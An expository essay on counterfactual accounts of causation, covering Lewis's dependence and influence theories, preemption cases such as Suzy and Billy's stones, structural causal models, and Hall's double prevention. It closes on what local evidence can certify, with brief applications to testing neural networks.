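# Counterfactual accounts of causal influence, and what local evidence shows about a system's causal role

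## Counterfactual dependence and what counts as local evidence

Counterfactual accounts of causation explain causal claims through conditionals about what would have happened otherwise. On the simplest account, a thrown stone caused a window to break if the window would not have broken without the throw. Philosophers took up the idea in earnest in the 1970s. Courts had already used it for generations to decide who caused an injury, and epidemiologists, econometricians and people who test neural networks now use versions of it. They all get their evidence from particular cases, such as one accident, one trial or one batch of test inputs, but they often draw conclusions that go beyond those cases. Whether the evidence supports such a conclusion depends partly on what the conclusion asserts, and therefore on what a counterfactual means.

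### From regularities to counterfactuals

In 1748 David Hume defined a cause as an object followed by another, where every object similar to the first is followed by one similar to the second. He then restated this, "in other words", as an object without which the second would never have existed. The American philosopher David Lewis pointed out in *Causation* (1973) that these are two quite different definitions, and that most of Hume's successors had worked from the first, which defines causes by regularity. The modern version of the regularity definition counts as a cause, roughly, any member of a minimal set of actual conditions that together suffice for the effect, given the laws of nature. Lewis objected that this can count things that aren't causes. A minimal set sufficient for an event may include one of the event's own effects, another effect of the event's cause, or a backup that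 would have produced the event had the real cause been missing.

Lewis had been working on an alternative to regularity accounts since he was about seventeen. In a 1958 term paper he defined "C causes E" as "Without C, no E, and with C, E", and said that this applied only to single events. Beebee (2022), in *The genesis of Lewis's counterfactual analysis of causation*, describes this as a break with the whole earlier debate, in which a cause and its effect had to fall under some law or regularity. On Lewis's definition, the Treaty of Versailles can be a cause of the Second World War even if no regularity links treaties of that sort to wars. The legal "but-for" test has the same form, though Beebee finds no sign that Lewis knew of it then.

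Even if a claim about one event does not assert a regularity, the grounds for believing it can include general knowledge. As Beebee notes, to find out what would have happened without C, an investigator has to suppose that C did not occur and use the laws to work out what would have followed.

### Closest possible worlds

The conditional "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" is stronger than a material conditional but weaker than a logical entailment. A material conditional is true whenever its first part is false, and striking a match does not logically entail that it lights. Collins adds in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption* that an extra condition can turn a true counterfactual false. The match would light if I struck it, but not if I struck it in the absence of oxygen. He compares ignoring this to learning that the closest town has no bank and inferring that the closest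 town with a restaurant has no bank either.

The comparison with distance is close to the theory itself. Robert Stalnaker in 1968, and Lewis soon after, interpreted counterfactuals by means of possible worlds, complete ways that things might have been, ordered by their overall similarity to the actual world. In Lewis's version:

> "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true when some world where A and C both hold is closer to the actual world than any world where A holds and C does not.

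The conditional is also trivially true if A holds in no possible world. "If I had struck the match, it would have lit" is true if some world where I strike it and it lights is closer to the actual world than any world where I strike it and it doesn't light. In a room with ordinary air, a world where the struck match doesn't light needs some further change, such as the removal of the oxygen.

Whether a counterfactual is true depends on what makes one world closer than another. Lewis gave weight both to the laws of nature and to exact agreement in particular facts, but he treated neither as inviolable. If the laws are deterministic and no world may violate them, even the smallest change in the present requires a different past all the way back, which he thought absurd. He preferred to keep the past the same until just before the supposed event, then allow a "small miracle", a slight local violation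 of law, to bring the event about.

Lewis's barometer example shows how this gives dependence a direction. If the air pressure had been higher, the reading would have been higher, but if the reading had been higher, the pressure would have been the same and the barometer would have been faulty. This is because a fault in one delicate instrument is a smaller departure from what actually happened than a change in the weather. Philosophers call reasoning from a changed effect to a changed cause "backtracking", and Lewis excluded it. Otherwise, two effects of a common cause would seem to depend on each other.

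Lewis hoped to derive the exclusion of backtracking from the similarity ordering, without stipulating that causes come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out a serious objection by Adam Elga. Suppose that Gretta cracks an egg at eight o'clock and fries it. Elga argues that one small miracle a few minutes later could join the actual future to a very different past, in which she never cracked the egg. That past would be wildly improbable, since it would include a rotten egg un-rotting in the pan, but it would break no further laws. If Elga is right, similarity alone does not keep the past fixed. Philosophers can still set backtracking aside, as the accounts that follow all do, but they need some other justification.

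### Lewis's definitions of 1973

Lewis used counterfactuals to define causation in three steps. Let c and e be distinct events, meaning that neither is part of the other.

1. Event e *causally depends* on c if e would have occurred had c occurred, and would not have occurred had c not occurred.
2. A *causal chain* is a finite sequence of actual events, each of which causally depends on the one before it.
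3. Event c is a *cause* of e if a causal chain leads from c to e.

When c and e both happened, the first half of step 1 is automatically true, because no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself. That leaves only the but-for question of whether e would have failed to occur without c.

Lewis needed chains of dependence because of preemption, in which one event causes the effect while a backup stands ready to cause it anyway. Suppose two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing her pull the trigger, holds his fire. The death does not depend on the first assassin's taking aim, since the second would have shot if she had not. But the death does depend on her bullet being in mid-flight, because by then the second assassin has given up, and the bullet's flight depends on her taking aim. These two steps of dependence form a chain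 that makes her taking aim a cause of the death. Chains do not work for every kind of preemption, and in *Causation as Influence* (2004) Lewis replaced simple dependence with a relation between the ways two events might have varied.

The 1973 definitions also assume determinism. To cover indeterministic worlds, Lewis later required only that the effect's chance of occurring would have been much lower without the cause.

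### Single events and general claims

*The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes claims about token causation, such as "The drought caused the famine", from claims about type causation, such as "Drowsy driving causes crashes". The first is about a particular drought and famine, while the second isn't about any particular drive. The entry separates both from claims about quantities, such as "how much I water my plant influences how tall it grows".

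Lewis offered no analysis of general causal claims, partly because their ordinary wording is loose. "Drowsy driving causes crashes" could mean that some drowsy drive has caused some crash, that every crash has a drowsy drive among its causes, or that every drowsy drive causes a crash. One well-investigated accident proves the first and weakest reading but neither proves nor refutes the other two. Most people who say the sentence probably mean that drowsiness makes a crash more likely, and for a long time philosophers analysed general causal claims in terms of probabilities.

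### Structural causal models

The other main version of the counterfactual approach uses equations instead of an ordering of possible worlds. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed its standard mathematical form, and the philosopher James Woodward developed it as an account of what causal claims mean. A structural causal model consists of a set of variables and an equation that fixes the value of each one. The variables may describe a single episode or a whole population.

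The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a model with three variables. Suzy and Billy each hold a rock near a window. Let S = 1 if Suzy throws and 0 if she does not, let B be the same for Billy, and let W = 1 if the window shatters. Suzy throws and Billy does not:

- S = 1
- B = 0
- W = max(B, S)

The last equation makes W equal to 1 if at least one of them throws. To work out what would have happened without Suzy's throw, we replace the equation for S with S = 0 and leave the others unchanged. Then W = max(0, 0) = 0, so the window doesn't break. Pearl writes this replacement as do(S = 0). It represents an intervention, a change to one variable that can affect the outcome only through that variable. Much like Lewis's small miracle, it changes the supposed cause without changing anything upstream.

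Now suppose that Billy had decided to throw if and only if Suzy did not. The equation for B becomes B = 1 − S. The actual values are still S = 1, B = 0 and W = 1, but do(S = 0) now gives B = 1 and hence W = 1, so the window breaks either way. A perfect film of the rock and the glass would be the same in both cases, even though the breakage depended on Suzy's throw only in the first. To tell the cases apart, an investigator also needs to know what Billy would have done if Suzy had not thrown. Lewis still counts her throw as a cause in the second case, through a chain of dependence like the one in the assassin example.

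The *do* notation also distinguishes intervention from observation. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20 per cent of days. On those days she has a 0.9 probability of eating a banana and, independently, a 0.9 probability of a migraine. On other days each probability is 0.1. An observer will find a migraine on about 65 per cent of the days when she eats a banana and on about 12 per cent of the days when she does not, even though bananas do not cause her migraines. If an intervention determines whether she eats one, her eating it carries no information about her potassium, and the probability of a migraine is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 either way. In symbols, Pr(migraine | banana) ≈ 0.65, while Pr(migraine | do(banana)) = 0.26.

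Every model leaves things out. For example, an equation that makes the flame of a gas grill depend on the gas and the igniter may be correct when there is oxygen in the air and useless when there isn't, but its symbols don't show that it relies on oxygen.

### Three senses of "local"

*Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002), a textbook on experiments in the social sciences, has a section titled "Most experiments are highly local but have general aspirations". The word "local" can mean several things, and arguments about local evidence go wrong when they switch from one meaning to another.

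Evidence may be local to one actual case, such as a single throw at a window, with no second throw to compare. It may be local to a bounded region of space and time, such as the few metres and the second or so between Suzy's hand and the glass. Or it may be local to a bounded set of inputs or conditions, such as rocks of a certain weight thrown at panes of a certain thickness. The tested region is this last set together with the interventions the investigator tried.

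One of these limits can apply without the others. A question about a single case can depend on facts outside the place where it happened, since Billy may be waiting round the corner. A drug trial with ten thousand patients in twenty countries covers many cases and a large area, but its evidence is local in conditions if every patient was under sixty and took the same dose.

### Three claims to certify

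An investigator who has found a cause may want to certify one of three claims. Certifying a claim means stating it along with its scope and either a proof or a probability of error.

- The *single-case claim*: X made a difference here. Without Suzy's throw, this window would have stayed whole.
- The *region-wide claim*: X makes this difference throughout a stated region. Any rock of 200 to 400 grams, thrown from within ten metres, would break a pane like this one.
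- The *transport claim*: X makes the difference elsewhere too. Rocks like these would also break the windows in the next town, whatever their glass.

One success can establish the single-case claim. One throw and one broken window are enough if the investigator knows that Billy had no plan to throw, that nothing else struck the glass, and that sound panes do not shatter on their own. But she needs reason to believe these other things, and some of them, such as the claim about sound panes, are general.

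The region-wide claim covers indefinitely many throws that nobody has made. Lewis's barometer is similar, because an instrument measures pressure properly only if its reading would have matched each of many different pressures, only one of which was actual. A single failure inside the stated region refutes such a claim, but any finite number of successes leaves untried values between and around the tried ones. To cover those values, the investigator has to add that the response does not jump between neighbouring values, that she drew her tests at random from the region, or that she understands the mechanism well enough to prove the result.

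Transport claims need still more evidence, as a case in Shadish and colleagues illustrates. In the late 1990s Judah Folkman's team in Boston reported that a new drug, Endostatin, shrank tumours by limiting their blood supply. Other respected laboratories could not reproduce the effect, even with drug supplies from Folkman's laboratory. They succeeded only after scientists had travelled to Boston to learn how to make, move and store the drug properly. The early failures showed that the effect relied on support factors, background conditions that a cause needs to produce its effect, which the other laboratories lacked. They did not show that the Boston result was false. Social scientists call this issue external validity. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity* explains it, in words from Shadish and colleagues, as "whether a causal relationship holds over variation in persons,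 settings, treatments and outcomes".

The same three claims arise when an engineer alters one internal value of a language model, runs the model on a thousand prompts and sees the output change each time. The first is that the value made a difference on those prompts, and she has good evidence for it. The second is that it makes a difference on every prompt of that type, which her employer may want to know. The third is that it will still do so after release, when users write prompts very different from those in the test set, which a regulator may want to know. Which of these claims does local evidence support, and with what added assumptions?

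## Two stones thrown at one bottle, and Lewis's account of influence

Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's, which was on target, flies through the space where the bottle had been. Suzy's throw clearly caused the breaking, and Billy's didn't. But if Suzy had not thrown, Billy's stone would have broken the bottle a moment later. The bottle would also have broken without Billy's throw, so the but-for test does not distinguish the two throws.

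Lewis calls it redundant causation when two potential causes are both present and either alone would have been enough to produce the effect. Sometimes the two are on a par, as when both stones strike the bottle at the same instant and equally hard. People are then unsure whether each throw is a cause or only the pair is, so Lewis set such cases aside as poor tests of a theory. In cases of preemption, such as when one stone breaks the bottle before the other arrives, people are sure that only the first stone's throw was a cause, so a theory that treats the two throws alike must be wrong.

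### Why a chain of dependence does not help

The 1973 analysis handled the case of the two assassins by using an intermediate event, the flight of the first assassin's bullet. The case of the two stones has no such event, because the breaking of the bottle doesn't depend on any stage of the flight of Suzy's stone. Suppose Billy's stone is 50 milliseconds behind Suzy's. If Suzy's stone had vanished halfway to the bottle, or even a centimetre from the glass, Billy's would still have broken the bottle. Billy's stone fails to break it only because it is already broken when his stone arrives. There is therefore no chain of dependence from Suzy's throw to the breaking, and by the 1973 definitions her throw isn't a cause.

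Lewis called cases like the assassins early preemption, because something stops the backup process before the effect occurs. He called cases like the stones late preemption, because the effect itself stops the backup process.

### Quasi-dependence

Lewis's first repair, published in 1986, relied on the idea that causation is intrinsic to the process connecting cause and effect. A property of a region is intrinsic if every exact duplicate of the region has it, and extrinsic otherwise. The weight of Suzy's stone is roughly intrinsic to it, but being the first to arrive is extrinsic because it depends on where the other stone is.

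In a second case, under the same laws of nature, Suzy throws the same kind of stone along the same path and breaks the same kind of bottle, but Billy is absent. Here the breaking depends on her throw. What happens between her hand and the glass is the same in both cases, apart from the minute gravitational pull of Billy's stone. If a process is causal because of its own character and the laws, then either both processes are causal or neither is. The one without Billy is causal, so the actual one must be too. Lewis said that the actual breaking *quasi-depends* on Suzy's throw. It does not quasi-depend on Billy's, because his stone never reached an intact bottle, so no complete process runs from his throw to the breaking that could match one in another case.

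By 2000 Lewis had decided that quasi-dependence was "a bad idea", mainly because of what Jonathan Schaffer had named trumping. Suppose a sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers hear both, and they know that in a conflict they must obey the higher rank. They advance because of the major's order, and the sergeant's order is only a backup. For all anyone knows, though, the sergeant's order had every effect in the soldiers' heads that it would have had if the major had kept quiet. If so, it began a complete process just like the one that occurs when only the sergeant shouts and the advance depends on his order. The advance therefore quasi-depends on both orders, so on this account both are causes, when in fact only the major's is.

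Lewis gave four more objections in 2004. In one, he imagines laws under which flying objects sometimes make small random jumps. Suppose the two stones are exactly alike. One sequence consists of Billy's throw, his stone's flight until just before it reaches the bottle's position, and then the impact of Suzy's stone. This sequence duplicates another in which Suzy is absent and Billy's stone jumps the last short distance and hits the bottle. The breaking would depend on Billy's throw in the second sequence, so it quasi-depends on his throw in the first. Another objection is that in some possible world God takes part in every causal relation between natural events, so causation there is never intrinsic to those events. The last two concern double prevention, in which a cause removes something that would have prevented the effect.

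The jumping stones and the intervening God matter only to someone who wants, as Lewis did, a definition that holds in every possible world. An accident investigator can ignore those examples, but the example of the soldiers is harder to ignore because it involves nothing unusual.

### From fragile events to influence

A simpler reply to the problem of the stones is that without Suzy's throw there would have been a *different* breaking, a little later and from another stone. This reply is sometimes enough. The outlaw Ned Kelly would have died eventually even if nobody had hanged him, but that would have been a very different death, so the hanging still caused his actual death.

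But the same reply applies to the bottle only if we treat its breaking as fragile, so that even a slight change in its time or manner would have made it a different event. Lewis objected that people do not ordinarily think of events this way. He had recently postponed a seminar talk from October to December instead of cancelling it, because he wanted that same event to take place. There is also no settled answer to how much an event could change before it became a different one.

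The philosopher L. A. Paul avoided the question by asking when the event happens. In her 1998 proposal, E depends on C if, without C, E would have happened later or not at all. Suzy's throw passes this test because it made the bottle break sooner, and Billy's fails it. Lewis liked the approach but saw no reason to favour causes that hasten an effect over causes that delay it, or to consider when an effect happens but not how. For example, the doctors who treated Kelly's wounds delayed his death until he was hanged, and Lewis counted them among the causes of that death.

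This led him to the idea of an alteration, which is a version of an event, or a near substitute for it, with its exact time and manner specified. A breaking 20 milliseconds later would have been an alteration of the bottle's actual breaking, and we don't need to decide whether it would have been the same event.

Lewis applied the idea to causes as well. If we ask what would have happened without Suzy's exact throw, the closest possibility may be one where she makes an almost identical throw, with almost identical results. One remedy is to imagine her throw cleanly removed from history. His new remedy was to consider many ways in which the throw could have gone. Let C and E be distinct events that both happened. Then C *influences* E if and only if three conditions hold:

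1. There is a substantial range of different alterations of C, including the actual one, and none of them is too distant from what actually happened.
2. For each alteration Cᵢ in this range, there is an alteration Eᵢ of E that would have occurred if Cᵢ had.
3. At least some of these alterations of E differ from one another.

C is a *cause* of E if a chain of influence, with one or more steps, leads from C to E. Influence is a pattern in which whether, when and how the effect occurs varies with whether, when and how the cause occurs. Ordinary dependence is a very simple case, in which the effect either happens or doesn't. Similar changes to the cause need not bring similar changes to the effect, and no continuous process needs to connect the cause to the effect.

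Lewis compared this to working out how a complicated machine is connected. You wiggle one part at a time and see what else wiggles.

### Changing each throw in turn

Suppose again that Billy's stone is 50 milliseconds behind Suzy's and that both are aimed at the same spot. The table shows what happens if we change one throw and leave the other as it was.

| Change | If made to Suzy's throw | If made to Billy's throw |
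|---|---|---|
| 20 ms earlier | Bottle breaks 20 ms earlier | Same breaking |
| 20 ms later | Bottle breaks 20 ms later | Same breaking |
| Heavier stone, same flight | Bottle breaks at the same time, from a harder blow | Same breaking |
| No throw | Bottle breaks 50 ms later, from Billy's stone | Same breaking |
| 100 ms earlier | Bottle breaks 100 ms earlier | Bottle breaks 50 ms earlier, from Billy's stone |
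| 100 ms later | Bottle breaks 50 ms later, from Billy's stone | Same breaking |

In the first four rows, every change to Suzy's throw changes when or how the bottle breaks, and no change to Billy's throw does. So Suzy's throw influences the breaking and Billy's does not, which is the correct result. The bottle breaks in every row, so someone who recorded only *whether* it broke would see no difference between the rows.

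The fifth row looks like a problem because if Billy had thrown 100 milliseconds earlier, his stone would have arrived first, and the breaking would have changed. Lewis responds in a footnote that we should set such alterations aside as "too distant" when we compare the two throws.

A little arithmetic shows how distant that is. Let s and b be the times at which Suzy's and Billy's stones would reach the bottle if nothing got in the way. The bottle breaks when the first stone arrives:

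t = min(s, b)

In the actual case, s = 0 ms and b = 50 ms, so t = 0 ms. Shifting s by less than 50 ms in either direction shifts t by the same amount, while shifting b by less than 50 ms in either direction leaves t unchanged. This contrast between the throws is complete as long as the shifts are smaller than the gap between the stones. If the gap were only 1 ms, making Billy's throw 2 ms earlier would change t.

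Influence therefore depends only on alternatives in a neighbourhood of the actual case. We can't infer from the influence of Suzy's throw on the breaking what would have happened if she had thrown a second later or from across the street. If she had delayed by more than 50 milliseconds, Billy's stone would have broken the bottle in the same way however long she waited. An investigator can establish the influence without considering these distant possibilities, but needs some idea of where the neighbourhood ends.

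Lewis gave no rule for deciding which possibilities count, and thought none was available. In an example he took from Michael McDermott, a fielder catches a ball that was heading for a high, thick wall with a window behind it. The catch kept the window from breaking if we count possibilities in which the ball was flying high enough to clear the wall. If we think these too far-fetched to count, the window was safe anyway. Lewis thought we may be inclined to say either, and that a good theory should explain our hesitation without trying to remove it.

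Jovanović, in *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation*, offers a charitable reading on which we should draw the limit so that changes to Suzy's throw count and changes to Billy's don't. On its own this is of little use to an investigator, who would have to know which throw was the cause before she could draw the limit. But he also gives a reason to expect that a suitable limit exists: the effect is more sensitive to changes in the real cause than to changes in the backup, so some size of change will matter only when made to the real cause. This suggests that the investigator could identify the cause without knowing it in advance, by making equal changes to both throws and shrinking them until only one throw still matters.

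### Orders, spells and gravity

On Lewis's account, the major's order influenced the soldiers' advance and the sergeant's did not. If the major had shouted "Take cover!" or "Retreat!" while the sergeant still shouted "Advance!", the soldiers would have taken cover or retreated. If only the sergeant had changed his order, they would still have advanced. Silencing one officer does not show this difference, since the soldiers would have advanced on the other's order.

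Lewis also describes a fantasy version in which no hidden interruption is possible, because there are no steps between a spell and its effect. By the laws of magic, the first spell cast each day takes effect at midnight. Merlin casts a spell in the morning to turn a prince into a frog, and Morgana casts the same spell in the evening. If Merlin had instead chosen to turn a king into a kangaroo, that would have happened at midnight. The prince would still have become a frog if Morgana had chosen a different spell.

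Simon Keller objected with a variation on the soldiers in which they know that the sergeant has a better view of approaching danger than the major. Both officers shout "Retreat!", and the soldiers retreat because they infer from the sergeant's order that they are in danger. If he had shouted anything else, they would have inferred no danger and obeyed the major, so they would still have retreated. Changes to the sergeant's order therefore seem to make no difference, even though it caused the retreat. Lewis replied that we can hold fixed the soldiers' thought that this is a time to obey the sergeant, in which case they would have followed whatever he shouted. His definition allows this because it does not limit us to the alterations closest to actuality. Still, it is hard to see why we should hold that thought fixed unless we already believe that the soldiers were following the sergeant.

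A different worry is that Lewis's account counts too many things as influences. Any two objects attract each other by gravity, so Billy's stone slightly alters the path of Suzy's, as does a distant planet. If each stone weighs 300 grams and they fly a metre apart for a second, Billy's stone moves Suzy's by about a hundred-billionth of a metre, roughly a tenth of the width of an atom. Strictly speaking, then, Billy's throw makes a difference to how the bottle breaks.

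Lewis first suggested that we can neglect such differences, much as we say that a box contains nothing when it contains a little dust. He saw that this was not enough, because a real cause may also make only a minute difference. If Suzy's stone was just ahead of Billy's and almost identical to it, removing her throw would hardly have changed the breaking either. His better answer was to compare how changes to each throw affect the breaking. Making Suzy's stone heavier or aiming it at the neck of the bottle changes the breaking a great deal, while doing the same to Billy's changes it hardly at all. If Billy's throw really did make about as much difference as Suzy's, Lewis accepted it as a joint cause.

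This makes influence a matter of degree. It depends on how many alterations there are, how far they are from the actual case, and how much the resulting effects differ from one another. Lewis gave no formula for combining these into one number. This hardly matters for the stones, because the two throws differ so much on every measure, but it matters in closer cases.

### Two balls that exchange paths

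Michael Strevens published a closer case in 2003. Two marksmen, Sylvie and Bruno, fire identical tiny lead balls at a jar. Bruno aims straight at it. Sylvie, who never misses, fires so that her ball will ricochet twice before reaching the jar. The balls collide in mid-air and exactly exchange paths and spin. Sylvie's ball follows Bruno's line and breaks the jar, while Bruno's ball takes the ricocheting path, too late to hit the jar.

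Sylvie's shot seems to be a cause of the breaking, since her ball hit the jar. But if she had fired a millisecond later, or a degree to the left, the balls would not have collided, and Bruno's ball would have continued along its own line and broken the jar at the same moment and in the same way. Strevens concluded that her shot has no substantial influence on the breaking. He also argued that no chain of influence leads from the shot to the breaking, so on Lewis's account her shot is not a cause.

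Sungho Choi replied in 2005 that there are two such chains. The first goes through the state of Sylvie's ball just before the collision. Her shot clearly influences that state. If the ball had been slightly heavier or had a different shape at that point, the collision would still have happened, but both it and the breaking would have gone differently. The second chain goes through the state of the ball just after the collision. If Sylvie had fired a ball with a different surface or electrical charge, the collision would still have happened, and the ball would have carried this difference to the jar. Choi found the influence by altering properties of the balls themselves, whereas Strevens had altered only their timing and position.

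Choi's reply preserves the verdict that Sylvie's shot was a cause, but not necessarily Lewis's claim about degrees. Most people would probably say that her shot was at least as much a cause of the breaking as Bruno's, and a judge would probably blame them equally. Bruno's shot influences the breaking directly, through its timing and direction and the mass and shape of his ball. Sylvie's influences it only through a chain, and a chain seems to transmit no more influence than its weakest link. The weak link allows two kinds of alteration in each case, mass and shape in Choi's first chain and surface and charge in the second. Her shot would then be markedly less of a cause than his.

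Counting kinds of alteration is a crude way to measure influence, and a defender of Lewis might say that the count doesn't matter as long as each shot has enough influence to count as a cause. But nobody has said how much is enough, and no single threshold seems to suit every case, since a real cause in one case may have less influence than a mere backup in another. A small change to the example also removes Choi's chains. If each ball could detect and destroy any ball that differed from it, then altering the mass, shape, surface or charge of Sylvie's ball would no longer affect, by way of her ball, how the jar breaks, even though her unaltered ball would still break it.

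### Backups that keep watch

Another group of cases comes from a 1969 article on moral responsibility by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A neuroscientist wants Jones to perform a certain action. She reads his brain, sees that he is going to do it anyway, and does nothing. If she had seen anything else, she would have taken control and made him do it. Jones's initial brain state caused his action, even though any other initial state would have led to the same action.

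Lewis discussed this case and treated it as early preemption. There is a moment after the neuroscientist has finished reading but before she would have taken over. The initial brain state influences how things are at that moment, including her decision to leave Jones alone. How things are then influences the action, because it is too late for her to respond to any further change. Two steps of influence therefore connect the brain state to the action, even though the brain state does not directly influence the action. Lewis kept chains in his definition for cases like this.

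Jovanović asks whether the same treatment works for two later counterexamples with a similar structure. In Schaffer's example, Pam presses a button in a locked room and electrocutes Vic. Bob sits in another room at a large switchboard and only watches. If Pam had pressed a millisecond late, Bob would have delivered the same shock at the same moment. The button had only just started working, so if she had pressed a millisecond early, it would have failed and Bob would again have stepped in. No change to Pam's action would have changed the shock, but Bob could have changed it in many ways with his switchboard. On the influence account, Bob therefore seems to be more of a cause than Pam, which is the wrong result.

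Jovanović, following an earlier reply by Noordhof, finds a chain of influence from Pam to the shock. Bob monitors the wire only up to a certain moment. Pam's pressing the button influences whether there is a signal in the stretch he is watching, which influences the signal further along, which in turn influences the shock. The first step has only two possible outcomes, signal or no signal, but Lewis's definition requires only that some of the outcomes differ.

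The other counterexample, which Ned Hall credits to Stephen Yablo, also involves Suzy and Billy, but this time Billy throws a Smart Rock, with sensors, an onboard computer and an extremely fast engine. It is programmed to make the bottle break exactly when and how it actually does. Suzy's throw is just right, so the Smart Rock never acts. If her stone had strayed in the slightest, at any point in its flight, the Smart Rock would have moved in and produced the same breaking.

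Suzy's throw still causes the breaking, but no change to it would have made any difference. Jovanović argues that the chains are gone as well, because the Smart Rock monitors the flight of Suzy's stone until the bottle breaks, so a change at any point in the flight would not have changed the breaking. He considers the reply that any real device needs time to react, so the breaking would still depend on a brief final stage of the flight. He rejects it because a definition of causation should also work under laws of nature that allow instant reactions. This seems right for the kind of definition Lewis wanted. The reply has more force for real devices, although the final stage may be too short to measure.

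Quasi-dependence, which Lewis had abandoned, gives the right answer here. Without the Smart Rock, an otherwise identical throw by Suzy would break the bottle, and the breaking would depend on her throw. Williamson (2020), in *Fragility Influence and Intrinsicality*, recommends returning to quasi-dependence, arguing that influence is too imprecise and that a correct account has to allow for the intrinsic character of causal processes. But trumping remains a problem for quasi-dependence, so each of Lewis's repairs fails on a case that the other can handle.

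### What removing a cause can hide

Suppose an investigator wants to find out by experiment which stone broke the bottle. She builds two machines that repeat the original throws and starts by removing one throw at a time. The bottle still breaks when she removes either throw, but it stays whole when she removes both. If she records only whether the bottle broke, the results are the same for Suzy's throw as for Billy's. She might wrongly conclude from the test without Suzy's throw that it did nothing.

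Next she delays Suzy's throw by 20 milliseconds and times the breaking with a high-speed camera. The bottle breaks 20 milliseconds later. When she delays Billy's throw by the same amount, the bottle breaks at the same time as before. She has found the cause without trying other bottles, distances or throwers. She needed a smaller change than removing a throw, and a finer measurement of the outcome. Engineers who switch off one component of a neural network face the same difficulty when a backup component takes over its work.

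The investigator has to experiment on new throws because, as Lewis said of his comparison with the machine, nobody can wiggle an event that has already happened. Lewis imagined an oracle that would tell us which counterfactuals are true. Without one, she has to assume that the new throws match the old ones in every respect that matters, including how far Billy's stone was behind Suzy's. If her machines released Billy's stone even slightly ahead of Suzy's, she would pick the wrong thrower.

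Testing small changes can also fail to reveal a cause, as it would with the Smart Rock. However an experimenter varied Suzy's throw, the bottle would break in the same way at the same time. She could reveal the throw's role by switching off the Smart Rock before varying the throw. But this would show what the throw does when the Smart Rock is off, and it was on during the original occasion. To apply the result to that occasion, she could point to a recording in which the Smart Rock never touched the bottle or Suzy's stone. The recording would settle whether Suzy's throw was a cause only if that depends solely on the laws of nature and what happened between Suzy's hand and the glass.

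## An escort pilot and a bonfire, and whether causes depend on distant facts

Philosophers have two reasons to doubt that causation depends only on the laws of nature and what happens between cause and effect. First, some causes work by removing a threat, and whether there was a threat can depend on facts elsewhere. Second, on one influential theory, the laws themselves depend on everything that happens anywhere. Either way, some causal facts about a region would be extrinsic to it, because an exact duplicate of the region could lack them. This seems to make it harder to find out what caused what by studying one place.

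### An escort and a bomber

In *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), Ned Hall imagines Suzy flying a bomber towards an enemy target, with Billy as her escort in a fighter. Far away from her, Billy shoots down an enemy fighter. Suzy notices nothing and bombs the target as planned. If Billy had not fired, the enemy pilot would have shot Suzy down and the bombing would not have happened. Hall calls this *double prevention*, because one event prevents a second that would have prevented a third.

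By the but-for test, Billy's shot caused the bombing, and most people would give him some of the credit. Yet nothing passes from his guns to Suzy's plane, and she flies just as she would have with no enemy and no escort. Hall asked people informally whether the shot was a cause, and their answers varied a lot, so he considered whether calling it a cause fits with our other beliefs about causation.

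One such belief is that a continuous series of intermediate causes connects a cause to its effect. No such series connects the dogfight to the bombing. We could try to fill the gap with absences, such as the enemy pilot's failure to approach Suzy and his failure to fire. Hall answers that these absences, if they are anywhere, lie along the route the enemy would have taken to reach her. That route need not cross the one she actually flew, because she might have swerved when she saw him. Hall also doesn't think we should simply accept that Billy acted at a distance. Even colliding balls would then act at a distance, since one collision can prevent another that would have prevented a third, and almost any laws of nature would allow action at a distance.

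Lewis's 1973 definitions make the problem worse because they count a chain of dependence as causation. Suppose the enemy pilot woke up because his alarm rang. If it had not rung, he would have missed his patrol, and Billy would have had nobody to shoot. Billy's shot therefore depends on the alarm, and the bombing depends on the shot, so by Lewis's definitions the alarm helped to cause the bombing. But the alarm only put the pilot where he could threaten Suzy and Billy could shoot him.

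### An order that nobody sent

A further detail creates the trouble for intrinsic causation. When Billy fired, the enemy pilot had no plan to attack anyone. He was waiting for radio instructions from his base, hundreds of miles away, which was about to order him to shoot down the nearest suitable target, Suzy. The base never sent the order because it learned that Billy had already shot the pilot down.

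Hall then changes facts that are no part of the shot or of Suzy's flight.

| Fact elsewhere | What would have happened without Billy's shot | Does the bombing depend on the shot? |
|---|---|---|
| The base is about to order an attack | The enemy shoots Suzy down | Yes |
| The base is about to order the pilot home | The enemy flies home and the bombing goes ahead | No |
| The base is about to order an attack, but a bomb under the pilot's seat is about to explode | The bomb kills the pilot and the bombing goes ahead | No |

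Billy's shot, the fall of the enemy plane, Suzy's flight and the laws of nature can be exactly the same in all three cases. A complete film of both planes would not show whether Billy saved the mission or shot down an enemy pilot who was about to go home.

Someone who wants causation to be intrinsic might say that the intentions of the officers at the base are also causes, which the film leaves out, and that a duplicate including them would also duplicate the dependence. Hall finds this ridiculous, because the officers wanted to stop the bombing and did nothing to help bring it about. Their intentions help explain why the bombing *depended on Billy*, but this does not make those intentions causes of the bombing.

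If no influence travels faster than light, the relevant circumstances can only be so far away. Suppose Suzy drops her bombs an hour after Billy's shot. Anything that could have saved or stopped her in that hour was within one light-hour of the target when Billy fired. A complete record of that sphere at that moment, together with the laws of nature, would be enough to determine whether the bombing depended on his shot. But the sphere reaches beyond Jupiter, so the limit helps little in practice.

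### Dependence and production

Hall concludes that the word "cause" covers two different relations. *Dependence* is simply counterfactual dependence between distinct events. *Production* is what we mean when we say that one event helped to bring another about. Production is transitive and runs through continuous intermediate steps, and whether it holds depends only on the intrinsic character of the process and the laws. Dependence need not have any of these features, but it can hold between absences, which production cannot.

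Production and dependence usually go together, and the puzzling cases are those where only one holds. Suzy's stone produced the breaking of the bottle, even though the breaking did not depend on her throw. Billy's shot did not help to produce the bombing, which nevertheless depended on it. Hall says the same about the rain in an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in which heavy rain in April saves a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it on fire in June. The June fire depends on the rain, since the forest would otherwise have burned in May, but the rain does not help to produce the fire.

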